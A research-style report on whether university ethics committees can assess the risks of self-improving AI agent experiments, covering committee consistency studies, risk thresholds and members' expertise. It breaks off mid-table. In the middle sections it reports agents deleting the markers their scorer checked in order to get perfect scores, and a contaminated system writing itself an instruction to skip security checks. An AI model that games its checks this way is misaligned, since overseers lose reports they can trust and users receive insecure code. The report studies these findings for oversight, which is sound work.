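# Can university ethics committees judge the risks of self-improving AI? The evidence on expertise, consistency and capture

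## What ethics committees do, and what a self-improving agent experiment would ask of them

A research ethics committee reads the plan for a study before it starts and decides whether the study may go ahead. Universities, hospitals and health services run these committees mainly to protect the people who take part in research, such as patients in a drug trial or pupils who fill in a questionnaire. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, research ethics boards in Canada and research ethics committees in Britain. This report uses "ethics committee" for all of them.

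A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own code, prompts, tools or training and keeps the changes that raise its performance. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. University researchers already build self-improving agents. Some of the risks are downstream harms, meaning harms to people outside the study caused by its results or by the system it builds. Those people could include the owner of a server that the agent reaches or a user of software that it later writes. Whether a committee that exists to protect participants can judge downstream harm depends on how the committee works and on what the experiment involves.

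### Who sits on a committee, and how it decides

Ethics committees are small and deliberately mixed. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History*, an American IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research involving humans, is more specific. It requires two members with expertise in the fields the board covers, one who knows ethics, one who knows the relevant law (compulsory only for biomedical research) and one from the outside community. Senior administrators may not serve. A board that reviews computing research should therefore have two members who understand computing, but they could specialize in how people use software rather than in machine learning. The University of Westminster's *University Research Ethics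 Committee* (2020) lists two doctoral researchers, two outside lay members and, by invitation, a data security manager, who is probably the member closest to the technical side of an AI experiment.

The committees that review health research for the National Health Service (NHS) in England are unusually well documented, though they are not university bodies. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes groups of up to eighteen expert and lay members who review about six studies in a four-hour meeting, or about forty minutes per study. The members are volunteers. The Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* (2026) gives a figure of about 900 members across 64 committees, with a turnover of 20%.

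Applicants submit an application form or protocol, with supporting papers such as the information sheet and consent form for participants. Members of NHS committees review these under ten headings. Four directly concern participants: their recruitment, the risks and benefits to them, their care, and their consent. Others cover the value and design of the study, the suitability of the applicant, and independent review. An applicant whose only subject is a computer program would have little to write under the four headings about participants.

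Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), members accept the applicant's account without checking whether it is true. They also do not reassess the quality of the science, which is the job of the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study. A committee that lacks relevant knowledge can consult a specialist referee, who advises on the points put to them but takes no part in the decision. Canadian boards may also consult advisers, who cannot vote and whose advice the board need not follow. These arrangements work well enough if members can tell that they need help and know what to ask, but they are much less useful if members do not notice the problem.

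A committee can approve a study, ask for changes, refuse it, or rule that it falls outside the committee's remit. British health committees must give a first answer within 30 days. Trace and Kolstoe note that this answer is usually provisional and lists concerns for the researcher to address. A study that raises no material ethical issue goes to a small sub-committee instead of a full meeting. British committees may also make an exception and review a study outside their normal scope if they think it raises a material ethical issue. In Canada, a board can stop research already under way, and the university cannot override a refusal.

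### How a self-improving agent works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good example because its builders, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, published both the method and the safeguards. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

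Their system starts from one coding agent: a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a modest body of Python code that gives the model a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model itself never changes. The code around it does. Each round begins when the system picks a "parent" from an archive of working versions, giving each version the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

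where a is the share of test tasks that the version solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. A version that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets about 0.05, so the system seldom picks a weak version but never rules it out.

Next, a second model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement, producing a new version. The system tests this version on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. It starts with ten tasks, adds fifty if the version can still edit code, and adds a further 140 if the version looks strong. It discards any version that no longer runs or can no longer edit code. It adds the rest to the archive, including mediocre ones, because a later success may descend from them, and then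 begins another round.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best version of the agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes that raised the scores were mundane, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, the best version reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench. So roughly a third of the gain seems to come from letting improved versions make further modifications.

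Zhang and colleagues ran every version of the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, under strict time limits. They confined the changes to the agent's own code, monitored them, and kept a full record so that they could trace or undo any of them. The agents could install software packages from a mirror, a copy of the public package libraries, but had no open internet access. The researchers found no harmful behaviour, and thought the work safe because of these safeguards and the limited ability of the models at the time.

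Later work has weakened the second ground. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a later system called AIDE² for eight days on much newer models. It proposed 99 rewrites of its own code and kept seven. On four outside benchmarks, the best version matched or beat an agent that engineers at their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Other designs drop the separate rounds, so nobody can inspect a change before the agent uses it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such design, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

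### An invented application

Suppose a doctoral student in computer science applies to the university's ethics committee. The student wants an agent to rewrite its own code for two weeks on the university's computing cluster, which other research groups share. The agent will score each new version on a public set of programming tasks and have internet access to install packages. Afterwards the student will publish the code and the best version.

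Many experiments like this involve no human participants, so they may never reach a committee. The Government of Canada limits review to research with living people or human biological materials, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that they needed no IRB approval because they had no human subjects. But some experiments do reach a committee, including an approved one with the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, so we assume here that this one has too.

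A reviewer would have to judge how well the agent is contained, whether it can game its score, what the student releases, and when the run should stop.

The student is asking for more access than the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The request is for "internet access for installing packages", but a connection that reaches a package library may reach everything else as well, and installing a package can mean running a stranger's code. A reviewer who knew the field would ask why a mirror of the package library would not be enough, and what enforces the limits on the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents received a tool description stating that they had no internet access, but a sentence in a prompt cannot block a connection, so the sandbox's network settings have to. On a shared cluster, the reviewer would also need to know which other groups' files the agent's account can open.

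Gaming is harder to spot from a form. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to fix a fault in which the language model made up results for tools it had never run. The scoring program detected the made-up results using special markers in the agent's logs. After only two modifications, one version earned a perfect score by deleting the markers, against instructions, while the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Srikanth and colleagues also used hidden data to choose which versions to keep. On a type of task not used in that selection, their agents' rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32% over the run. The student proposes a public test set and mentions no hidden one.

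The release matters because flaws can pass from version to version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a few contaminated test tasks led a self-improving system to write itself a standing instruction to skip a routine web security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean test. A student who publishes the highest-scoring version could unknowingly release a similar flaw. A reviewer would want to know who will inspect the code for faults that the score does not measure, and whether the sandbox will be released with it.

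The committee also needs to know what would stop the run early, since "two weeks" only covers the case where nothing goes wrong. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, by a different group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when something does. The researchers had models optimise small programs that check permissions before acting, then changed the permission rules. In 22 of 48 runs the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive held a correct one every time. Scoring the programs afresh under the new rules removed the problem on the original tests, though a few failures appeared on independent ones. The researchers also showed that if every new proposal fails its checks, a system that keeps its current version by default will go on running it even when that version has failed them too. The tasks were artificial, and all 22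 cases came from one of the two models tested. But the experiment reused the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive, so the result bears fairly directly on a design like the student's. The reviewer should ask which events would pause the run, who is watching at the weekend, and which version the system falls back on. The committee itself is too slow to make these decisions during the run, because at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace the agent would produce five or six versions a day, and an NHS committee holds ten full meetings a year.

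### Expertise, consistency and capture

The weight a committee's verdict deserves depends partly on whether any member has the expertise, meaning enough knowledge of machine learning to find risks that the applicants did not mention. This standard is demanding because members take the application on trust. Hapeshi (2015), a thesis on members of NHS committees, found that they see themselves as a team in which specialists and generalists contribute different things, so one or two suitable specialists might be enough. Expertise would not settle everything, since machine learning specialists themselves disagree about how large the risk is.

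It also matters how consistent committees are, meaning how often different committees reach the same decision on the same application for the same reasons. The reasons matter because two committees could both send the student's form back for changes, one over the internet connection and the other over the wording of the data storage plan, and only the first would have made anyone safer. Even consistent committees can be wrong, because they might all miss the same problem.

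A committee with able members can still fail through box-ticking, which means completing the review forms without the thinking about risk that the forms are meant to prompt. For example, a student might write "the agent will run in a sandbox", and the members might move on to the next heading without asking what the sandbox blocks.

A captured committee serves the researchers it reviews, or its own institution, instead of the people it should protect. The university appoints and pays for the committee, gains from the student's publications, and would be embarrassed if the agent broke into someone else's server. Those interests can make the committee more lenient or needlessly cautious, and the Government of Canada gives both as reasons to keep a university's own lawyers off its ethics board.

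## What happens when several committees review the same application

Researchers have measured consistency directly by sending one application to several committees and comparing their replies. They have done this mostly with health studies, such as drug trials and research on premature babies, so the results bear only indirectly on self-improving agents. The results do show how much a verdict depends on which committee gives it. If committees differ a lot over medical research, which they have reviewed for decades, they will probably differ at least as much over a kind of experiment that most of them have never seen.

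### Eighteen applications, three committees

Much of the early British evidence came from researchers who wrote, usually in frustration, about having to get one study past many committees. Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making* (2006), ran a fairer test with a range of applications. Between February 2004 and February 2005, all three health research committees in one English region reviewed the same 18 applications. One committee acted as the lead for each application, and the applicant received only that committee's decision. The other two received the application as an unlabelled dummy among their real ones, though members may sometimes have guessed.

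All three committees reached the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. Some of this agreement could be luck, because most of the decisions were "provisional" requests for changes or information, and committees that nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

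The calculation is short. With three committees, each application gives three pairs of decisions to compare, or 54 pairs in all. Angell and colleagues counted the only "favourable" decision as "provisional", which makes 12 applications unanimous and supplies 36 matching pairs. On five more applications two of the three committees agreed, which adds five pairs. On the last one all three differed. The observed agreement is therefore

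41 / 54 = 0.759

The 54 decisions consisted of 43 provisional, nine unfavourable and two "outside remit". If the committees had handed these out at random in the same proportions, any two of them would have matched with probability

(43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² = 0.663

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.759 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.285

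Angell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73, which ranges from no agreement beyond chance to fairly strong agreement. The sample of eighteen applications is small, and because so many of the decisions were provisional, the result depends on the few that were not. Without the one application that all three committees refused, kappa would be 0.07.

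For a dangerous experiment, the pattern of refusals matters more than the overall figure. Six of the 18 applications were refused by at least one committee. All three committees refused one of the six, two refused another, and only one refused each of the other four. Those four applicants could have avoided refusal by going to either of the other committees. The committees also agreed less often about studies that changed patients' care (two out of five) than about studies that only measured something (five out of six), though these numbers are too small to be reliable.

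Different committees responded to one application with a refusal, a request for changes, and a ruling that the study was outside their remit. An experiment with a self-improving agent and no human participants would be likely to split committees in the same way. Regulators and committees can also disagree about remit. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) gives the example of a project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals, which the board at Johns Hopkins University had exempted from further review. After the results came out, the federal office that oversees such boards said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full approval, with patients' consent, before starting.

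### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the reasons

Committees that all give a "provisional" verdict may have quite different concerns. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) compares 54 decision letters about 18 applications to three committees, apparently the same set that Angell and colleagues used. The committees differed in the problems they found and the remedies they asked for. They raised consent most often, followed by scientific design and the care of participants. They raised community considerations, probably the category closest to downstream harm, least often.

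The Health Research Authority, which runs the English health committees, tests their consistency through an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate (ShED). It sends about twenty committees a real application that has already been reviewed, and they discuss it at a meeting and return their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises.

Fifteen committees took part in ShED 19, which concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They made 315 comments, which Trace and Kolstoe sorted into 130 themes. Only eight themes came up at more than half of the committees. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six refused. The minutes do not show why some committees refused when others with similar discussions did not.

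Many of the less common themes were administrative, such as the wording of the information sheet, and disagreement about those is mostly a nuisance to the applicant. But the committees also differed over safety: ten commented on side effects or on the infection getting worse, and five did not. The researchers had already addressed these points in their documents, so the five may have been satisfied. However, minutes of this kind don't show whether a committee checked a risk and was satisfied or never thought of it. If a committee said nothing about the student's sandbox, its minutes would leave the same uncertainty.

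In ShED 20, twenty committees reviewed a study of a box meant to make it safer for parents to sleep beside a newborn baby. They raised 87 themes, 14 of which came up in at least half of the committees. Nineteen committees commented on how parents would use the box. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five rejected the application, either on safety grounds or because the study included vulnerable mothers.

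Trace and Kolstoe turned these comparisons into a consistency score. They call a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees raised it, although their lists include a few that exactly half raised. A committee's score is the share of its themes that were top themes. For example, two committees in ShED 19 each raised 35 themes, of which only five were top themes, so each scored 0.14. The average was 0.23 in ShED 19, the herbal medicine exercise, and 0.35 in ShED 20. Trace and Kolstoe think the lower average reflects how contentious the herbal medicine study was. If they are right, committees reviewing a study of a self-improving agent would probably score low too.

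A committee can also score low because it notices a risk that the others miss. Suppose a committee raises ten themes, five of them top themes, and scores 0.50 for consistency. If one member then asks what prevents the agent from reaching the open internet, and no other committee has asked this, the score falls to 5/11, or 0.45, even though the question makes the review more useful. Rare expertise would lower a committee's score, so the score works better as a description of a group of committees than as a target for any one of them.

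Both ShED exercises were also partly artificial. The committees knew their decisions would have no effect, and some seem to have been unusually thorough while others said surprisingly little. They also could not question the researchers, a step that normally settles many concerns.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided both problems by acting as mystery shoppers. With the Health Research Authority's help, they sent one application to 12 committees whose members did not know it was a test. The trial, called WHEAT, would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around a blood transfusion, with opt-out consent, meaning that babies would join unless their parents objected. The researchers attended six meetings, were available by telephone for the others, and sent standardised written answers to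 the 11 committees that required them. The twelfth refused the trial without any correspondence.

Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and three refused it because of opt-out consent. One of those three called it "recruitment without consent", while some committees had raised no concern about it. Another committee at first thought that opting out did not seem ethical, but approved the trial after seeing more evidence. Trace and Kolstoe applied their score to the minutes and found an average of 0.32. This is close to the figure for ShED 20, so the artificial setting probably does not explain most of the inconsistency.

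Knowledge of the subject did not remove the disagreement either. One of the three refusals came from a committee designated to review research involving children. The 12 committees may also not have been typical, since 61 of the 88 that the Health Research Authority invited declined to take part. Committees that agree to have their consistency tested may well be more confident in it than those that decline.

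### How much risk is too much

These exercises compare whole reviews, in which risk is one topic among many, but other researchers have asked about risk alone. In American research on children, the judgement of risk can decide whether a study goes ahead, because a study that offers the children no direct benefit is allowed only if its risk is "minimal" or "a minor increase over minimal". The regulations define minimal risk as the risk that people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations, but they do not define a minor increase.

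In 2002, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of American review boards and asked them to classify the risk of procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, 2004). The table below shows some of their answers. Its rows do not add up to 100% because chairs could also say that they did not know.

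| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (an electrical test of the muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| One dose of a drug with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

In the last row, the chairs knew the harm and its exact probability, and Shah and colleagues told them to assume no other side effects. They still disagreed, with 37% placing the study in a category that a board could approve and 59% thinking it too risky. According to Shah and colleagues, a child faces about the same chance of death on a single car trip across town in rush hour, which is surely part of daily life.

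Shah and colleagues suggest that the variation has two causes, a lack of data about risks and the vagueness of the categories. Missing data cannot explain the answers about the drug, since the chairs had the number. They seem to have disagreed about where the line between categories falls, or about whether a small chance of death belongs with everyday risks at all. Both causes would apply to a self-improving agent. Nobody could give the student's committee a reliable figure for the chance that the agent reaches an outside server, and no rule sets a limit on that chance.

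The chairs in the survey answered alone, about hypothetical studies, and discussion with colleagues might have changed some of their answers. Only 71 of the 262 chairs the researchers approached were chosen at random, although 84% of eligible chairs responded.

Boards split similarly over real studies. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) cites a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 American boards. Seven considered its risk minimal and allowed a faster procedure, under which approval took 32 days on average. The other 24 gave it a full review, and approval took an average of 82 days. *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* mentions an HIV project in which the boards of 11 clinical sites assessed the risks and benefits of the same protocol differently.

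Some of this variation is deliberate. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* explains that the American regulations intentionally let each board decide what level of risk is acceptable, out of a commitment to local control. But boards may not feel able to use that freedom well when research is new. In a national survey of chairs, *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025), a third of respondents reported that they lacked preparation to assess the scientific value of early-phase trials and the risks and benefits to participants. Boards reviewing self-improving agents would not have the long record of past research that exists for early-phase drug trials.

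### Agreement can be borrowed, and it can be wrong

Committees sometimes agree almost completely. Kästner and colleagues submitted two studies to boards in Germany and Austria, one that screened children for a rare inherited disease and one that tested a treatment for stroke. None of the boards' 34 decisions was a refusal. Patel and colleagues describe an American study in which nurses noted everyday failures on their wards. It went to 14 hospitals, and all of them obtained approval without revisions.

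These reviews were not independent of one another. Kästner and colleagues first obtained approval from the board at each study's coordinating centre, then sent the application to the other boards. The coordinating boards asked for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other, while no later board asked for more than ten. Four of the boards accepted an earlier decision without doing their own review. Patel and colleagues gave every hospital a kit containing a ready-made application and consent form, which a board in Texas had already approved. Their study was also unlikely to raise concerns, since it involved no contact with patients.

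This way of working saves a great deal of time, and it makes sense if the first committee did its job properly. But a long list of approvals may rest on only one careful review. A research group might write a standard application for self-improving agents, and the first committee might miss that the agent has an open internet connection. Later committees would then receive the same text along with a letter of approval, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the experiment was safe.

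Even independent committees can agree and be wrong. Kappa measures only how far committees agree with one another, so three committees that all accept "the agent will run in a sandbox" without a question would count as perfectly consistent. Measuring whether reviews protect people would help, but researchers have made little progress on that. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) gathered 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions, but none of these defined either term in a way that others could measure. Many studies instead measured things like membership, policies and waiting times. So when a strict committee and a lenient one disagree, there is usually no evidence about which served participants better.

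Inconsistency does at least put a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If the herbal medicine trial deserved a refusal, the nine committees that gave provisional opinions were wrong, and if it did not, the six that refused it were wrong. At least six of the 15 committees therefore made a mistake. There might have been more, because the minimum assumes that the majority was right. The argument also assumes that the application had one correct answer, which some defenders of variation would dispute.

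### Whether committees ought to agree

The argument for tolerating variation is that committees make moral as well as technical judgements. They weigh the value of new knowledge against the interests of the people who bear the risk, and two sensible groups can weigh these differently. Angell and colleagues, citing the philosophers Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin (2004), distinguish differences of moral judgement, which might be unavoidable, acceptable or even desirable, from differences due to irrationality, carelessness or conflicting interests, which are faults to reduce.

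In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan draw on a comparison with criminal sentencing to defend discretion, with safeguards to limit inconsistency. They argue that anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions faces a dilemma. Following something like an algorithm guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while using discretion lets those factors in but produces inconsistent decisions.

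Judges need discretion because two burglaries that look identical on a charge sheet may differ in ways that justify treating them differently. In the ShED exercises, every committee reviewed the same case, so the variation must have come from the committees rather than from differences between cases. Friesen and colleagues could reply that this variation is worth accepting, because any rule strict enough to remove it would also stop committees from responding to the details of a case. That seems right for many medical studies, but it still matters how much harm the variation does, and that depends on what goes wrong when a committee is too lenient.

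Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* offers a more optimistic defence of this variability. When boards disagree, reasonable people can discuss why and may eventually reach something like a public consensus. But boards first have to find out that they disagree, and two universities that privately reach opposite verdicts on similar agents won't find out without something like routine cross-review or published decisions.

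Another defence is that conditions differ from place to place. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American boards, and all of them favoured local review. One described a study of parenting skills that would have most helped poor young mothers. The researchers planned to run it at a private hospital that accepted only paying patients. Nothing in the protocol revealed the problem, but the local board knew the hospital. A university committee reviewing an agent could have the same advantage. It might know, or easily find out, that the student's computing cluster also holds another group's medical records.

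But Klitzman found much less support for the claim that boards reflect the differing values of their communities. His interviewees often said they did, but none gave him a clear example. One chair in a rural area thought his patients were warier of research than people in the city where he had trained. As he explained it, though, the difference seemed to come from less exposure to research and, for some people, a three-hour drive to the hospital. Klitzman concluded that discrepancies between boards appeared to reflect the culture and history of institutions, and the personalities of chairs and outspoken members, more than community values. Interviews cannot prove that differences in values never matter, but these interviewees were defending the local system and had good reason to offer a clear example.

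Some variation between committees is plainly error rather than a difference in moral outlook. Under federal guidance, American boards should not count payment to participants as a benefit of a study, but 10% of the chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues did so when judging whether research offered children a direct benefit.

The studies do not show that inconsistency between committees is always a fault or always defensible. The disagreement over WHEAT looks largely moral, because the committees had all read the same case for opt-out consent but disagreed about what consent requires. The herbal medicine exercise is harder to classify because the minutes do not record the reasons for the refusals.

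The student's application would raise both factual and moral questions. The factual question is whether the network settings stop the agent from reaching the internet, and a committee that fails to ask it has made an omission. Committees could reasonably disagree about the moral question of whether a doctoral thesis justifies a small remaining chance of damage to somebody's server. But they can only begin to answer it once someone has asked the factual one, so a committee that did not know what risk it was accepting cannot defend its leniency as a moral judgement.

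### When the harm can leave the campus

Local discretion is easiest to defend when the risk stays local. If one hospital's board accepts a slightly riskier drug trial than another would, the people exposed are mostly patients the hospital recruits, and they can refuse to take part. But the downstream harms of a self-improving agent could fall on people in any country who have not consented, so a committee would be applying its own tolerance for risk to people it does not represent.

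Variation also has a different effect in this situation. Suppose that three universities each receive a proposal for the same dangerous experiment, and that each committee refuses with probability 0.4, the rate in ShED 19. If the committees decide independently, the probability that all three refuse is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

In the other 93.6% of cases, at least one committee does not refuse, and the experiment can go ahead somewhere. Two refusals do little to protect the outside world if the third university lets the agent run. The most permissive committee therefore determines whether there is any danger, though further approvals would add to it.

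Stricter committees would help less than one might expect. If ten universities each refused a dangerous proposal 90% of the time, all ten would refuse it only about 35% of the time. A 90% refusal rate would be reliable for risks confined to a committee's own participants, but if any single approval could release the risk, the ten committees together would fail more often than they succeeded.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, and each can only imperfectly estimate whether it would do good. The party with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to act, and that estimate is likely to be too high. As the number of parties grows, so does the chance that one of them will do something harmful, even if all of them are careful. Ethics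 committees fit this description fairly well, although they only permit experiments, and a researcher still has to want to carry them out.

If a study instead needs approval from every committee, the strictest one decides, and good research may never start. The calculation therefore doesn't justify giving every committee a veto, because that would replace mistaken approvals with mistaken rejections.

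A single researcher can also reach the most permissive committee by reapplying. Gale and colleagues advise researchers whose application still fails after a clear written defence to resubmit it to another committee with a detailed justification, which the Health Research Authority's guidance allows. That is sensible advice for a trial like WHEAT, which most committees thought acceptable, but researchers could do the same with a proposal that most committees would reject for good reason. University researchers usually have less choice because they answer to their own institution's committee, but a refused project could still move to a collaborator at another university.

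The 6.4% figure depends on generous simplifications. It counts every provisional opinion as permission, although a committee might use one to insist on a proper sandbox, or might refuse later if the answers were poor. The rate of 0.4 comes from one contentious medical study. In ShED 20 and WHEAT, a quarter of the committees refused, which would put the chance of three refusals at 1.6%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because committees share guidance and training and read the same application. A plainly bad proposal will therefore tend to alarm all of them. Suppose every committee refuses the same 40% of proposals and accepts the rest. All three would then refuse together 40% of the time, compared with 6.4% if each refused 40% independently. Real committees probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Angell and colleagues' committees refused one application in six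 on average. If they had decided independently, all three would have refused the same application about once in 216. It happened once in 18. A single case proves little, but it is what we would expect if some applications look bad to every committee.

Shared habits can also lead every committee to miss the same danger. If recognizing a danger requires knowing how self-improving agents work, and no committee has a member with that knowledge, the chance that any of them will refuse the application because of that danger is close to zero, however many review it.

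## What committee members know about machine learning

It is hard to find out whether committees have members who understand how self-improving agents go wrong, partly because "knowing about machine learning" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

### Vocabulary, checking and finding

The most basic ability is knowing the vocabulary. A member with this ability knows what an agent, a package and a sandbox are, and could read the doctoral student's application and explain the plan correctly to a colleague.

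Checking a stated safeguard takes more technical knowledge. If a student writes that the agent will run in a sandbox, a committee member needs to know what would establish this, such as network settings that the agent cannot change and a record that someone tried to get out of the sandbox and failed. The member can see from the application what to ask about, but still has to recognise a good answer.

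Finding a risk that the application doesn't mention is harder still, and only members who can do this are fully expert. The student never mentions a hidden test set, and a member would notice the omission only if they already knew that agents sometimes game a score when they can see how it works.

A committee with vocabulary alone may overrate itself, because the application will read smoothly and nothing in it will seem strange.

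### What members and their advisers report

Most researchers have studied members' knowledge through surveys and interviews. The widest collection of such work is *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025). The review found 38 studies of how boards choose and train members, of which 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies. Sixteen of the 38 came from the United States alone. A trade article, Kusterbeck's *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*, brought the review to American board staff in January 2026.

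Twenty-one of the 38 dealt with scientific expertise, and their findings were milder than the trade article's headline. Only a minority found that boards generally lacked the range of expertise to do their job. Problems came up more often with unfamiliar or complicated subjects, including data science and new technologies as well as neuroscience, paediatrics and HIV research. Tumilty and colleagues ran their search in February 2022, so their review cannot show what members know about the coding agents the student would use. Much of the evidence is also members' own opinion of their boards, which seldom reveals gaps they are unaware of.

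The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) is more critical. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The three organisations reviewed earlier research, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private AI and data science institutions, and interviewed eight specialists in research ethics and AI. They concluded that many committees lack the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of AI. Members are often unpaid volunteers who may not have time to review an application in full, so a committee could miss risks that its members are able to recognise.

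The three institutions also concluded that a single committee will struggle to predict harms such as bias or later misuse. This conclusion rests on the judgement of specialists rather than on any test of committees. The project also produced six mock research proposals, each raising common ethical problems in AI and data science, which experts at a workshop thought useful for training. The proposals could be used to test committees, but they are meant to prompt reflection, so a committee's discussion of them would need to be scored to show what its members had missed.

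In 2021, Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues asked in *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* whether American boards were up to the task. The paper, which grew out of a workshop, offers analysis and recommendations but does not measure what members know, although people often cite it for the view that boards are not up to the task. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, states that worry most clearly in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. He says that many of the risks of AI products may be hidden inside a "black box", and that researchers and board members may not know all the right questions to ask about it. Both groups may therefore miss risks that an application does not state.

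In March 2024 the University of Oxford's central ethics committee, which sets policy and leaves reviewing to subcommittees, held a half-day workshop on the ethics review of AI research. Committee members met with researchers in computing, medicine, law, philosophy and other fields. Four committee members and four researchers who had applied for approval opened the discussion by describing what worked and what reviews missed. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), who all took part, report in *Ethics Review of AI research* that participants generally agreed that existing committees and principles were a good basis for reviewing AI. Participants also recommended training for members, criteria for separating high-risk AI research from low-risk, and a panel of AI specialists to advise the subcommittees. The university has since begun to set up the panel. These recommendations suggest that participants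 saw a shortage of people who could find or check risks, but nobody at the workshop tested whether there was one.

For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 15 members and ten heads of secretariat from ten health research committees in Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. Ten of the 15 members had served for more than five years, so general inexperience does not explain their difficulties. Only one was an information technologist. One head of secretariat said that staff could check that forms were complete but could not judge algorithmic fairness or bias.

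By that account, the office has no way to check an applicant's claim that an algorithm treats patients fairly. The speaker was an administrator whose job may never have included judging algorithms, but others in the study described training that focused on clinical trials and barely covered AI. The committees studied also lack money and staff, so those at wealthier universities may do better.

Surveys of members have focused on what they would like to learn. The European ethics review project irecs sent a questionnaire to committee members and other ethics experts through four European organisations. It covered their experience, the gaps they see and the training they prefer. irecs' *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes* uses the answers in an analysis of four technologies, including AI in health. Such a survey is useful for planning courses, but it measures only the needs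 that members recognise. A member who has never heard of an AI agent deleting the markers that its score depends on will not ask for a course about it.

Members have had little training to draw on. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* cites a 2017 review of 66 studies and 106 ethics courses, none of which offered training aimed at AI in healthcare. More help exists now. In Australia, for example, the NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives researchers and committees a set of questions to work through. Such questions can teach vocabulary and prompt members to check safeguards, but they help members find a risk only if whoever wrote the questions foresaw it.

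### What boards raise in their meetings

Observing committees at work avoids relying on members to rate themselves. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading American academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The meetings covered 104 applications.

The researchers checked each application against seven requirements of the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people. They noted every relevant requirement that the application did not adequately address, then went through the recordings to see whether the board brought it up. The table gives the results for six of the seven.

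| Requirement | Applications with a gap | Board raised it | Board did not raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
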